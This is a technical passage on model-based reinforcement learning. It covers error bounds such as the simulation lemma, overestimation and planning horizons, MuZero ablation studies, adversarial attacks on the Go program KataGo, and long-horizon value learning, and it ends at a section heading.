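If goals refer to observations instead of true states, a perfect agent may not need the transition probabilities. Nayebi proved that it still needs a memory. Suppose two corridors look identical, but the charger is behind the left door 90% of the time in one and 10% of the time in the other. An agent that remembers which corridor it entered can find the charger 90% of the time. An agent that forgets averages 50% across the two corridors, whichever doors it picks, so it succeeds 44% less often than the agent that remembers. Any agent that averages more than 50% must distinguish the corridors in memory.

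Such choices don't reveal the agent's probabilities, because it picks the same door whether the probability is 60% or 90%. An observer can work them out by offering a lottery with known odds as the alternative and varying those odds.

### Having a model and using it

None of these results shows that an agent plans. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem establishes that the policy encodes a model but leaves open what the agent does with it. An agent could satisfy the theorem by reading its actions from an enormous table in which someone had stored the best action for every goal and every history. An observer could extract the probabilities from this agent's choices, yet the agent never predicts anything. It fails the causal test for planning because it contains no representation of future steps.

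No real agent could hold such a table, because the number of possible goals grows too fast as their depth increases. A trained network needs a more compact way to produce the answers, and simulating the future is an obvious candidate. Planning is therefore plausible in a very general agent, but establishing that it happens requires experiments on the network's internals.

Richens and colleagues also conclude that there is "no model-free path to general agents". This is right in the sense that a general agent ends up with the information a model would contain, however its developers trained it. The theorem doesn't settle the practical question of whether developers should build in a separate model.

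### How model errors grow with the horizon

An agent that plans with a model will usually have a slightly wrong one. The simulation lemma bounds the resulting error in the agent's value estimates. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced the lemma in work on exploration. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives the usual version and a tighter one.

The lemma measures the model's error in a state by adding up the absolute differences between the true and predicted probabilities of each possible next state. If the true probabilities are 70% and 30% and the model predicts 69.5% and 30.5%, the total is 0.01. Only half of that is misplaced probability, because the total counts the same 0.5 percentage points once for each outcome. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest such total in any state.

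Assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the model has them right. Let $V$ be the true value function of some policy and $\hat V$ its value according to the model, with $P$ and $\hat P$ now standing for the full sets of true and predicted transition probabilities under that policy. Subtracting one Bellman equation from the other cancels the rewards and leaves

$$V - \hat V = \gamma(P - \hat P)V + \gamma \hat P(V - \hat V)$$

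The first term is the new error from this step, and the second is the error carried back from later steps. Every value lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, so none is further than $1/(2(1-\gamma))$ from the midpoint. Subtracting the midpoint from $V$ doesn't change the first term, because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. The first term is therefore at most $\gamma\epsilon/(2(1-\gamma))$. If $\Delta$ is the largest value error in any state, the second term is at most $\gamma\Delta$. Putting the two together gives

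$$\Delta \le \frac{\gamma\epsilon}{2(1-\gamma)} + \gamma\Delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta \le \frac{\gamma\epsilon}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ appears twice because a mistake can affect all later rewards and because the model makes a new mistake at every step. Errors in predicted rewards are less serious, as *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also notes. If every predicted reward is off by 0.01, the value is off by at most 1% of its maximum, whatever the discount factor. A transition error of the same size can do far more damage:

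| Discount factor | Usual bound, as a share of the maximum value | Sharper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.5% | 4.3% |
| 0.99 | 49.5% | 33.1% |
| 0.999 | 499.5% | 83.3% |

The usual derivation gives an impossible error of 499.5% because it counts another 0.5% of the probability as misplaced at every step, even after all of the probability has been misplaced. Lobel and Parr instead track how much of the predicted distribution is still correct. At least 99.5% of the correct part stays correct at each step, so at least about 61% of the distribution is still correct after 100 steps.

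*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) gives an example that reaches its bound, so the bound can't be improved. In the real environment, the agent stays in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step. In the model, the agent has a 0.5% chance per step of falling into a state that gives no reward and that it can't leave. The paper concludes that further progress has to come from training models differently, because better analysis of the same error won't help.

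In many tasks, model errors do less damage than this. Suppose the can robot always recharges when its battery is low, and its model puts the chance of the battery staying full at 69.5% instead of 70%. The value of a full battery is then wrong by about 0.3% of the maximum (two cans at every step), whether the discount factor is 0.9 or 0.99. A wrongly predicted drop in charge adds one trip to the charger, after which the robot carries on as before. The damage depends largely on whether mistakes are reversible, which $\epsilon$ doesn't measure.

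The lemma compares two values of the same policy. An agent that picks the best policy according to its model can lose up to twice the lemma's bound, because it may overrate the policy it picks and underrate the one it should have picked. At a discount factor of 0.99, this loss can reach 66% of the maximum.

### Acting on inexact values

Now suppose the model is right but the stored state values are off by up to $\alpha$. The agent looks one step ahead, adds each action's expected reward to the discounted estimate of what follows, and takes the best action. Discounting shrinks the error in each comparison to at most $\gamma\alpha$. The agent may overrate one action by that much and underrate the best one by the same amount, so its choice costs at most $2\gamma\alpha$. If it makes such a mistake at every step, the discounted total is

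$$\text{loss} \le \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\alpha$$

The course notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* (2023) give the bound in this form and add that it is probably loose. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, tightened an earlier bound of this kind by Dimitri Bertsekas. They saw their result as a partial justification for approximating values, since it means that small errors can't make a greedy agent arbitrarily bad. But at a discount factor of 0.99, the loss can still be 198 times the error.

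Searching further ahead reduces the loss. If an agent looks $h$ steps ahead with a correct model, the only error comes from the value estimate at the end, and that error is multiplied by $\gamma^h$. If the agent searches again after each step, its loss is at most $2\gamma^h\alpha/(1-\gamma)$, by the same argument.

| Steps of lookahead | Largest loss at 0.9, in multiples of $\alpha$ | Largest loss at 0.99 |
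|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 198 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 181 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 121 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 73 |

Ten steps of search cut the bound by more than half when the discount factor is 0.9, but by less than a tenth when it is 0.99. Each extra step of search therefore helps least on tasks with long horizons, which need search most. The model is also rarely correct, so a deeper search adds more of the errors that the simulation lemma describes.

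The worst case again occurs only when the errors combine in a particular way. If all the estimates are too high by the same amount, the agent's choices don't change. The can robot's two options with a low battery differ by about half a point, so errors of up to 0.24 in each stored action value cause no loss. The bound for stored action values, $2\alpha/(1-\gamma)$, would allow a loss of 4.8 points for errors of that size.

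### Why the best-looking option is overrated

An agent that picks the action with the highest estimated value makes a systematic error, because it tends to pick an action whose value it has overestimated. Suppose ten actions are all worth exactly 0, and the estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates is about 1.5 on average. With a hundred actions, it is about 2.5.

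This affects Q-learning, the standard temporal-difference method for learning optimal action values. Its target is the reward plus the discounted maximum of the estimates in the next state, so any overestimate in that maximum enters the target and spreads to earlier states. If every state has ten such actions and the errors persist, the estimates end up too high by about $1.54\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ on average, or 14 points at a discount factor of 0.9 and 152 at 0.99. If the values are stored in a table, the errors fade with more experience. A neural network may keep some of them, because it can't fit every value exactly.

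Even a large overestimate is harmless if it is the same everywhere, but it is larger where the agent has more options or noisier estimates. An agent might have to choose between a certain reward of 1 and a room with ten actions that are all worth 0. Ignoring discounting, the room looks worth about 1.5, so the agent will often give up the certain reward and get nothing.

Double Q-learning, which Hado van Hasselt introduced in 2010, keeps two sets of estimates learned from different experiences. It uses one set to pick the action and the other to estimate that action's value. If their errors are independent, an overestimate in the first set doesn't make one in the second more likely, so the room's estimated value averages 0, its true value. When the actions differ in true value, the method can underestimate the state's value, because it sometimes picks an inferior action using the first set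 and then takes that action's lower value from the second.

Search has the same problem, because it compares many imagined futures and picks the one that looks best. With ten actions per step, there are a hundred plans of two steps and a million plans of six. If the errors were independent, the best-looking of a million worthless plans would look almost 5 standard deviations better than it is. The effect is smaller in practice because plans share many steps and therefore many errors, but longer plans still introduce more errors that can make a bad plan look good.

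### When a shorter horizon is better

An agent can plan with a lower discount factor than the one its designers use to judge it. With a perfect model, the only possible benefit is saving computing time. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that a lower discount factor can also lead to better choices when the model is learned from limited data.

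Their explanation is overfitting, which means fitting the accidents of a small sample. After two tries, an event with even odds looks either certain or impossible half the time. An agent that plans with a high discount factor may base its whole plan on such an accident. At a discount factor of 0, it considers only the next reward, so the transition probabilities don't matter and (barring ties) only one policy can be optimal. Jiang and colleagues proved that the number of policies that could be optimal for some set of transition probabilities never falls as the discount factor rises. With 10 states and 2 actions, that number eventually reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. When more policies could be optimal, a bad one is more likely to look best by luck.

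Let $\gamma_e$ be the discount factor by which the designers judge the agent and $\gamma$ the one with which it plans. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent has tried each action $m$ times in each state, then with probability at least $1-p$

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{\gamma_e-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_e)(1-\gamma)} + \frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{p}}$$

Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of policies that could be optimal at $\gamma$. The first term is the loss from ignoring the distant future, which falls as $\gamma$ rises. The second is the loss from planning with a model estimated from limited data, which rises with $\gamma$ but shrinks as the data grow. The best planning horizon should therefore be neither the shortest nor the longest, and should lengthen as the agent gathers more data.

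Jiang and colleagues saw this in 1,000 random environments with 10 states and 2 actions, where $\gamma_e$ was 0.99. As they raised the planning discount factor, the learned policy's performance under the model always improved, but its real performance improved at first and then got worse. With more data, the turning point came at a higher discount factor.

The bound is far too loose to locate the turning point. With 20 tries per action, $\gamma$ at 0.9 and 95% confidence, the first term is 90 and the second is at least 82, while no policy can earn more than 100. So the formula explains why a best horizon exists, but the evidence that it matters comes from the experiments.

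### When a shorter horizon hides what matters

Offline reinforcement learning means learning from a fixed record of past behaviour, and many methods cut this record into short segments. In *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nidadala and Guthi (2026) constructed small tasks in which shortening the horizon this way does damage that no amount of data can repair.

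In the first task, the agent goes left or right at the start and then passes through a long chain of states. Going left leads to a reward of 1 at the end, and going right leads to no reward. If every training segment starts after the choice and stops before the reward, the segments look the same for both actions, so no method that sees only these segments can tell which action is better.

This is less surprising than it sounds, because the segments leave out both the choice and its result. Learning from short segments can work if they connect, as the eight short episodes described earlier did. Here, they would connect only if they covered every step and the states showed which way the agent had gone. The proof assumes that neither is true.

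The second task is more troubling, because the agent sees everything and still goes wrong. Suppose it can take or decline one point at each of 11 steps, but loses 20 points at the end if it has taken any. Taking every point gives a total of −9, which is worse than the 0 it would get by declining them all. An agent that counts only the rewards of the first 11 steps will take every point, and so will an agent that has a perfect model but plans with a discount factor below about 0.91.

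That is the loss in the first term of Jiang and colleagues' bound, which doesn't shrink with more data. The two results are compatible, but they favor different discount factors. With little data, a low discount factor protects the agent from chance errors in its model, but in this task it also leads the agent into the penalty.

How much value an agent loses by planning over a short horizon depends on the environment. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, identified features of the rewards and transitions that limit this loss when the model is accurate. When the can robot's battery is low, recharging is better than searching at any discount factor above 0.4. A robot judged at 0.99 therefore loses nothing by planning at 0.5, although the first term of the bound would allow a loss of 98% of the maximum value.

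## Experiments that take apart agents with learned values and search

The error bounds describe the worst case. To see what happens in practice, researchers use ablation, in which they remove or replace one component of a trained agent, leave the others unchanged and compare the scores. This method works well for agents that search, because a researcher can switch the search off, let it run longer, or give it the true rules of a game instead of a learned model.

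Many of these experiments used MuZero, which combines a learned policy, a learned value function and a learned model with a search.

### How MuZero chooses an action

MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi by searching with the exact rules of each game. MuZero has to learn a substitute for the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues built this substitute from three functions that are trained together, in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019). The first encodes recent observations, such as the last 32 screens of an Atari video game, as a latent state. The second takes a latent state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next latent state. The third predicts a latent state's value and a policy prior, which is the network's first guess at good actions before any search.

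At each move, MuZero builds a tree of imagined futures, starting from the present latent state. It runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari, and each simulation has three stages:

- Selection: MuZero follows the highest-scoring actions through the tree until it reaches an action it hasn't tried there.
- Expansion: it predicts the reward and latent state that follow this action, adds the new state to the tree, and predicts a value and a policy prior for it.
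- Backup: it goes back along the path. For each action on the path, it adds up the predicted rewards from there on and the value of the new state, with discounting, and averages the result into that action's value.

The score in the selection stage combines the value found so far with a bonus from the prior:

$$\text{score}(a) = Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(a)}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the average value of action $a$ in the simulations so far, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. $P(a)$ is its prior, $N(a)$ is the number of times the search has visited it, and $N$ is the total for all actions in that state. The factor $c$ starts at 1.25 and grows slowly with the number of visits.

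Suppose there have been 16 visits. Action A has a prior of 0.8, a value of 0.40 and 12 visits, so its score is $0.40 + 1.25 \times 0.8 \times 4/13$, or 0.71. Action B has a prior of 0.2, a value of 0.55 and 4 visits, so its score is $0.55 + 1.25 \times 0.2 \times 4/5$, or 0.75, and the search explores B next. If that simulation returns a value of 0.30, B's average value drops to 0.50 and its score to 0.67. A's score rises to 0.72, so the search goes back to A.

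MuZero chooses its real action using the visit counts of the options, not their values. If the search had stopped after 16 visits, MuZero would have chosen A with a probability of 75% early in training and a higher probability later. B had the higher value, but it was based on only four visits. Choosing by visit count therefore gives some protection against options that look good because of an error.

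The prior can also keep an action out of the search. The search gives an untried action a value of 0, so with a prior of 0.1% its score is only about 0.04 after 800 simulations. The search won't try it unless every other action looks almost worthless. During training, MuZero adds random noise to the prior at the root of the search tree so that the search occasionally tries such actions.

To train the network, MuZero takes a stretch of real play and runs its model for five steps along the actions it took. It then adjusts all three functions to bring their predictions closer to three targets. The reward target is the reward MuZero received. The value target in board games is the final result. In Atari, it is the rewards over the next few steps plus the search's value for the state after them, which is bootstrapping again. The policy target is the share of visits each action got in the search,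 so the policy gradually learns to match the search's visit shares. In the example, the prior for A would move from 80% towards 75%.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at the three board games without being given their rules. It also beat R2D2, the best earlier Atari agent, which had no model, on 42 of 57 games. In Go, MuZero kept improving when Schrittwieser and colleagues let it search for up to 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training, and it matched search with AlphaZero's perfect model. In Atari, the score levelled off at around 100 simulations, and the policy prior played well even without search.

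### Switching off the search in training and in use

Search could help MuZero by supplying targets for the policy, by choosing the actions that produce the training data, and by choosing actions after training. Hamrick and colleagues separated these effects on eight tasks. Three involved controlling simulated bodies (Acrobot, Cheetah and Humanoid), and two were Atari games (Ms. Pacman and Hero). The other three were Minipacman (a small maze game), Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) and 9×9 Go.

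The simplest agent looked only one step ahead to compute its policy targets and otherwise chose actions from the policy prior. Later variants added full search in one place at a time. Scores are scaled so that an untrained network gets 0% and the complete MuZero gets 100%.

| Search for policy targets | Search for gathering data | Search at test time | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | No | No | 46.7% |
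| Full | No | No | 68.5% |
| One step | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Full | Yes | No | 90.3% |
| Full | Yes | Yes | 100% |

About four fifths of the improvement over the simplest agent comes from search during training. Search improves both the training targets and the training data, and these two uses seem to help in different ways, since each adds 20 to 22 points alone and together they add almost 44. The agent learns from better targets which action was right in a given state, and better data includes states that a weaker player would rarely reach.

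The results varied between tasks in ways the medians don't show. Cheetah, Sokoban and Go gained more from better targets, and the other five gained more from better data. Search at test time usually added little, but Acrobot and Go depended on it. Even the simplest agent used its model for one step, so the comparison doesn't measure the whole benefit of having a model.

Searching deeper during training mattered less than one might expect. When Hamrick and colleagues limited the tree search to two steps, agents still did reasonably well, even in Sokoban and Go. Bootstrapping helps explain this, since each round of training with a two-step search carries information about later rewards back another couple of steps.

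### When more search does harm

More search can lower an agent's score, which should not happen if search only corrects errors in learned values. When Hamrick and colleagues gave trained agents 625 simulations per move on the seven tasks other than Go, their median score was 4.7 percentage points lower than with the normal budget of 50 or fewer. Scores on Acrobot and Sokoban improved slightly with more simulations, scores on Minipacman got worse, and the other tasks showed no clear trend. Very large budgets during training also lowered the final score on many tasks.

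Errors that accumulate in the learned model could explain this, as the simulation lemma suggests. Hamrick and colleagues checked by replacing the model with each task's real simulator. The results improved, but the median gain over the normal agent was only about 2 points. In Ms. Pacman the score more than doubled, but the simulator also revealed information that a player can't see, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

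Replacing the search method with breadth-first search reduced performance far more. Breadth-first search ignores the policy prior and tries every action before looking any deeper. Sokoban has five actions, so five simulations are enough to evaluate the result of each and take the action with the highest value. With the real simulator, the value function is the only learned part this agent uses. Its performance still collapsed, to well below that of an agent that followed the policy prior without any search.

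The likely reason is that the value function is unreliable in states the agent seldom visits. Suppose the usual action leads to a state worth 0.9, and the agent estimates that value accurately. Four unusual actions lead to states that are really worth 0.5, but the agent's estimates for them have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.4. About half the time, at least one of the four looks better than the usual action, and the agent takes it. This is the overestimation problem from the theory of Q-learning, concentrated in states where the agent has the least experience. MuZero normally avoids it because the prior steers the search away from those actions.

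Hamrick and colleagues also tested the common argument that planning should help in unfamiliar situations. They trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. Search with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, but scores fell sharply beyond that. Search with the true simulator helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but scores levelled off far below those of agents trained on the new mazes. Even the agents with the true simulator got worse with 3,125 simulations.

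Search in a new maze works only if the values and the prior are roughly right there, but if they are right, the agent hardly needs the search. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that the extra computation may be better used for more training.

### What MuZero's model gets right

MuZero's model is trained only to predict rewards, values and policies, so it can leave out any detail of the screen or board that doesn't affect them. The idea behind this is value equivalence. A model is value-equivalent for a set of policies if it gives every policy in the set its correct value, even if it gets other things wrong.

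How useful such a model is for planning depends on which policies the set includes. Suppose the can-collecting robot always recharges when its battery is low. A model that wrongly predicts twenty cans for searching on a low battery would still give this policy exactly the right value, because the policy never searches on a low battery. But a robot that used the model to look for a better policy would choose to search on a low battery, and would soon run out of charge and need rescuing. A model is safe for finding the best policy if it is value-equivalent for all deterministic policies.

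In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues measured how close MuZero comes to this. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), 30 to land a spacecraft in a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. From a given state, they had the model predict the total reward for a sequence of actions, then compared the prediction with the total those actions earned in the real environment.

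The first test of MuZero's model used the policy that had produced its training data, where the model should be most accurate. Its predictions were almost exact over short horizons, but the error grew steadily as the horizon increased to 10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout, the same numbers of steps over which the model had trained. The model therefore wasn't fully value-equivalent even for the agent's own policy.

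He and colleagues then tested every possible sequence of 8 actions in Cart Pole and of 4 actions in the other two tasks. In all three, the less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error. They also used models from early in training to evaluate the better policies that the same agents learned later. The errors were large in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. This seriously limits planning, because searching the model more deeply won't find a good policy if the model doesn't give that policy a high value.

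To see how much this matters when the agent chooses actions, He and colleagues replaced MuZero's value function in the search with random rollouts in the model. They ran the search with either the learned or the true model, and with either the policy prior or equal priors for all actions.

| Task | Learned model, equal priors | Learned model, policy prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Worked partly, far below the true model | Better than the prior alone, by a limited amount |
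| Lunar Lander | Failed completely | Better than the prior alone, by a limited amount |
| Breakout | Failed completely | No better than the prior alone |

The policy prior saves time, and it also keeps the search on action sequences where the model's errors are smaller, as He and colleagues confirmed in Cart Pole. MuZero's good scores therefore don't show that its model is accurate, because the prior steers the search away from the model's mistakes.

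The test without a value function is harsh because the rollouts could run for 128 steps in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout, while the models were trained on rollouts of only 10 and 5 steps. Some of the failure may come from using the models well beyond the lengths they were trained on. In the same study, the complete MuZero, which searches with its value function, played substantially better than its policy prior throughout training.

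That last result seems to conflict with the small gain from test-time search that Hamrick and colleagues found. One explanation, from He and colleagues, is that the policy may already be close to optimal by the end of a long training run, so search has little left to improve. They also suggest that the model may help mainly by giving the network more steps of computation to represent values and policies, rather than through planning. This is speculation, and they point out that their findings may not carry over to models that also learn to predict observations.

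### Do these tasks need deep planning?

Hamrick and colleagues raise the obvious objection to their results that many popular tasks may not require sophisticated lookahead, even if they seem to. Their agents solved 97% of the Sokoban puzzles, so better planning could hardly have improved the score. Cart Pole and Breakout reward quick reactions more than long calculation.

The objection is a good reason not to conclude that search is useless. A trained policy can replace most search on a familiar task, but that is weak evidence about tasks that need exact calculation in positions the agent has never seen. Go is closer to such a task, and both Hamrick and colleagues and Schrittwieser and colleagues found that search during play made a clear difference in Go.

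If a task needed no lookahead, extra search should waste time and leave the score unchanged. The objection therefore doesn't explain why extra search made the agent worse, or why breadth-first search with a perfect simulator did worse than no search. Those results come from errors in the learned values, which a harder task doesn't remove. The clearest evidence comes from Go, where the rules are known exactly, the programs play far better than people, and search matters.

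### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

In Go, two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo was the strongest freely available Go program when researchers began to attack it. It searches much as AlphaZero does, using the exact rules and a learned policy and value function. Its search budget is set in visits per move, each roughly equivalent to one of MuZero's simulations. At 4,096 visits per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

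In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent, or adversary, specifically to beat KataGo. The adversary learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The first version tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. They then blocked this trick with a simple rule and trained the adversary again.

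The new adversary lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 97% of its games at 4,096 visits, although it played so badly in general that it lost to human amateurs. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stayed above 99% for most of each game and often dropped sharply only one move before the capture.

More search lowered the adversary's win rate, but it still won 82% of games when KataGo had a million visits per move and 72% when KataGo had ten million, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Each of these figures comes from only 50 games, so the drop from 82% to 72% could be chance, but the fall from 97% is too large to be.

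KataGo's search can't easily correct this mistake, partly because it evaluates the end of each imagined line of play with the same network that misjudges ring-shaped groups. Averaging over thousands of lines reduces random errors, but not an error that all the lines share. Discounting doesn't shrink the error either, because board-game programs of this type use a discount factor of 1. The search corrects the value only when its lines reach the capture, and the prior may direct few of them there.

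Wang and colleagues found further signs that the fault lies in the network. They compared its internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, so that the ring was complete in one and open in the other. A few groups of units in one layer responded very differently to the two positions. When KataGo's developers later trained the program on ring positions, the activity of the same units changed.

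The weakness affects more than one program, and people can exploit it too. A Go expert on the team learned the method from game records and, without computer help, beat a top-ranked KataGo program in more than 90% of games. Other people used the method against several other leading programs.

An adversary looks for the worst case, so a 97% win rate doesn't mean that ordinary play often exposes this weakness. KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. But long sequences of moves can cause mistakes even without an adversary. In a ladder, one player chases a group across the board in a zigzag, and beginners learn to follow it to the end. ELF OpenGo, another superhuman program, still didn't handle ladders perfectly when its researchers gave it more simulations.

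### Attempts to repair it

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using ring positions as the starting point for a small share of its practice games. KataGo soon beat the original adversary almost every time. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether this and two other defences would hold against adversaries that could adapt.

For the second defence, they trained KataGo against an adversary, trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. For the third, they replaced the usual convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They trained it from scratch through games against itself. The table includes results for one of the attacks from *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the same research.

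| Program | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Same ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Another ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
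| KataGo after nine rounds | Same separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

Newly trained adversaries beat all three defences, usually with another version of the ring attack. People hardly notice the differences between these versions and can defend against all of them, but KataGo had learned to handle only the ones it had already faced. Tseng and colleagues ruled out convolutional networks as the cause and suspect training by self-play. A program that plays only against itself faces an opponent with the same habits, so it may never need to value ring-shaped groups correctly. Similarly, He and colleagues found that MuZero's model was least accurate for actions the agent seldom chose.

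In the "gift" attack, which doesn't involve rings, KataGo gives away two stones and needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the capture. The attack worked less well when KataGo searched more. One separately trained ring attack nearly stopped working when KataGo searched eight times as much. Search can therefore repair some errors in learned values, and it works best when the consequences of the error appear within a few moves.

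The defences made attacks require more computation, and training against any fixed attack took little. Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took about 18 times as much computation as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest faster ways to generate many different attacks, training against a varied population of opponents, or updating the program while it is under attack.

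A network that mixes convolutional and transformer blocks may do better than one that uses either type alone. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *ResTNet*, alternated the two types and trained the network on a million human games. In games against the original adversary that began from 24 known ring positions, this program lost 24% of the time, compared with 70% for a purely convolutional program with the same training. The mixed network also predicted more accurately who would own each point at the end of the game, and it recognised ladders correctly 80% of the time instead of 59%. This suggests that better values protected the program in a way that more search couldn't. However, the adversary was fixed, and earlier defences had also passed that kind of test.

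*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same design also improves ordinary play, raising the win rate in full-size Go from 53.6% to 60.9%. KataGo has since started training transformer networks too, and its public training site reported in September 2026 that the training was going well. Changing the architecture alone does not guarantee protection against such attacks, since Tseng and colleagues' transformer lost 78% of its games to a ring attack even with a large search budget. The decisive test for KataGo's new networks is to play them against an adversary trained specifically to beat them.

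## Experiments on learning values over long horizons

An adversary trained to look for errors exposed KataGo's mistakes about ring-shaped groups. Over long horizons, learned values can go wrong even without an adversary, because temporal-difference learning bases each estimate on the next one. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more data and a larger network would fix this problem, using about a thousand times the usual amount of data.

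### A billion recorded steps

The agents learned offline, from a fixed record of behaviour, to control simulated robots. In one task, a robot arm moves eight cubes to given positions. In two others, which are versions of the puzzle Lights Out, the arm presses buttons on a board of 20 or 24. In the fourth, a humanoid walks through a giant maze. For each task, scripted robots generated up to a billion transitions (single steps) by moving random cubes, pressing random buttons or walking to random places.

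Park and colleagues idealised the conditions so that long sequences of decisions would be the main difficulty. They gave the agents exact positions instead of camera images and removed some test goals that might have required skills not covered by the data. They also checked that standard methods worked on tasks with two cubes or 16 buttons when trained on the same kind of data.

They then ran four standard methods on the hard tasks. One only imitates the recorded behaviour. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) and SAC+BC learn values by temporal differences. Contrastive reinforcement learning (CRL) learns, without bootstrapping, to distinguish states that followed an action from unrelated states.

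With a billion transitions, all four methods scored 0% on the task with eight cubes. On the 20-button puzzle, SAC+BC succeeded in 17% of attempts with a million transitions and 16% with a billion. Its agents usually reached one of the five test goals and never reached the other four, so they had not partly learned to solve the puzzle in general. IQL and CRL levelled off near 20% for the same reason.

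Larger networks didn't solve the problem either. The largest had 591 million parameters, about 35 times as many as the standard one, and took eight days to train. It did better on some tasks but still failed on the cubes, and performance sometimes fell as training went on. Park and colleagues also tried transformers, other learning rates and five times as much training. Several of these changes helped in the maze, but none worked across all four tasks.

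CRL reached 84% in the maze after training on 10 million transitions, compared with 25% for SAC+BC. This fits the idea that bootstrapping causes the poor results. But CRL did about as badly as the other methods on the cubes and puzzles, so bootstrapping can't be the only cause.

The easier versions don't isolate the effect of length, because a task with eight cubes takes more steps than one with two and also allows far more arrangements. Park and colleagues therefore built a much simpler task to study that effect.

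### The combination lock

The lock has a row of states with two actions in each. The correct action moves the agent forward, and the other sends it back to the start. The agent loses a point at every step until it reaches the goal. Rewards are not discounted, so the true value of a state is minus the number of steps left. In a lock with 4,096 states, the starting state has a true value of −4,095.

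Park and colleagues compared two ways to learn the action values on locks with 256 to 4,096 states. In one-step learning, the target is the next reward plus the best estimate for the next state. The 64-step version adds up 64 recorded rewards and the best estimate for the state reached after them. In the longest lock, information about the goal passes through about 4,000 estimates to reach the start with one-step learning, but only about 64 with the 64-step version. A longer lock also has more correct actions to memorise, but both methods have to memorise the same ones.

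As the locks grew longer, one-step learning lost performance faster than 64-step learning. The two methods had similar errors against their training targets, but one-step learning had a much larger error against the true value, and this error increased with distance from the goal. Larger networks and lower learning rates made little difference. Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with slightly different data in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* and found that the value error of one-step learning grew about a thousandfold between 512 and 4,096 states.

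A few lines of algebra show how the training error can be small while the value error is large. Let $e_t$ be the amount by which the estimate at step $t$ differs from its one-step target, and $\epsilon_t$ the amount by which it differs from the true value. Along the correct path,

$$Q_t = r_t + Q_{t+1} + e_t, \qquad Q^*_t = r_t + Q^*_{t+1}$$

where $r_t$ is the reward for that step. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $\epsilon_t = e_t + \epsilon_{t+1}$. The value at the goal is known, so repeating this up to the last step before it gives

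$$\epsilon_t = e_t + e_{t+1} + \cdots + e_{H-1}$$

Training measures each $e_t$ separately, but the value error is their sum. Suppose every estimate in the longest lock is 0.01 higher than its target. The average squared training error is only 0.0001, yet the value at the start is wrong by about 41 points. If each error were instead positive or negative at random, the training error would be the same, but the errors would mostly cancel, and the typical error at the start would be 0.64.

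Xu and colleagues found that the total error grew a thousandfold when the lock was eight times as long. Adding up equal errors would give only an eightfold increase if they all had the same sign, and about a 2.8-fold increase if their signs were random. So the individual errors must also have become larger or more one-sided. One possible reason is that training stopped after a million updates, before accurate values had spread all the way back from the goal.

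The error is also largest where the agent most needs accurate estimates. A wrong action in the first state wastes one step, so the two actions differ in value by only 1 point. Just before the goal, a wrong action loses more than 4,000 points, so even a poor estimate is enough to choose correctly.

### Longer targets and what they cost

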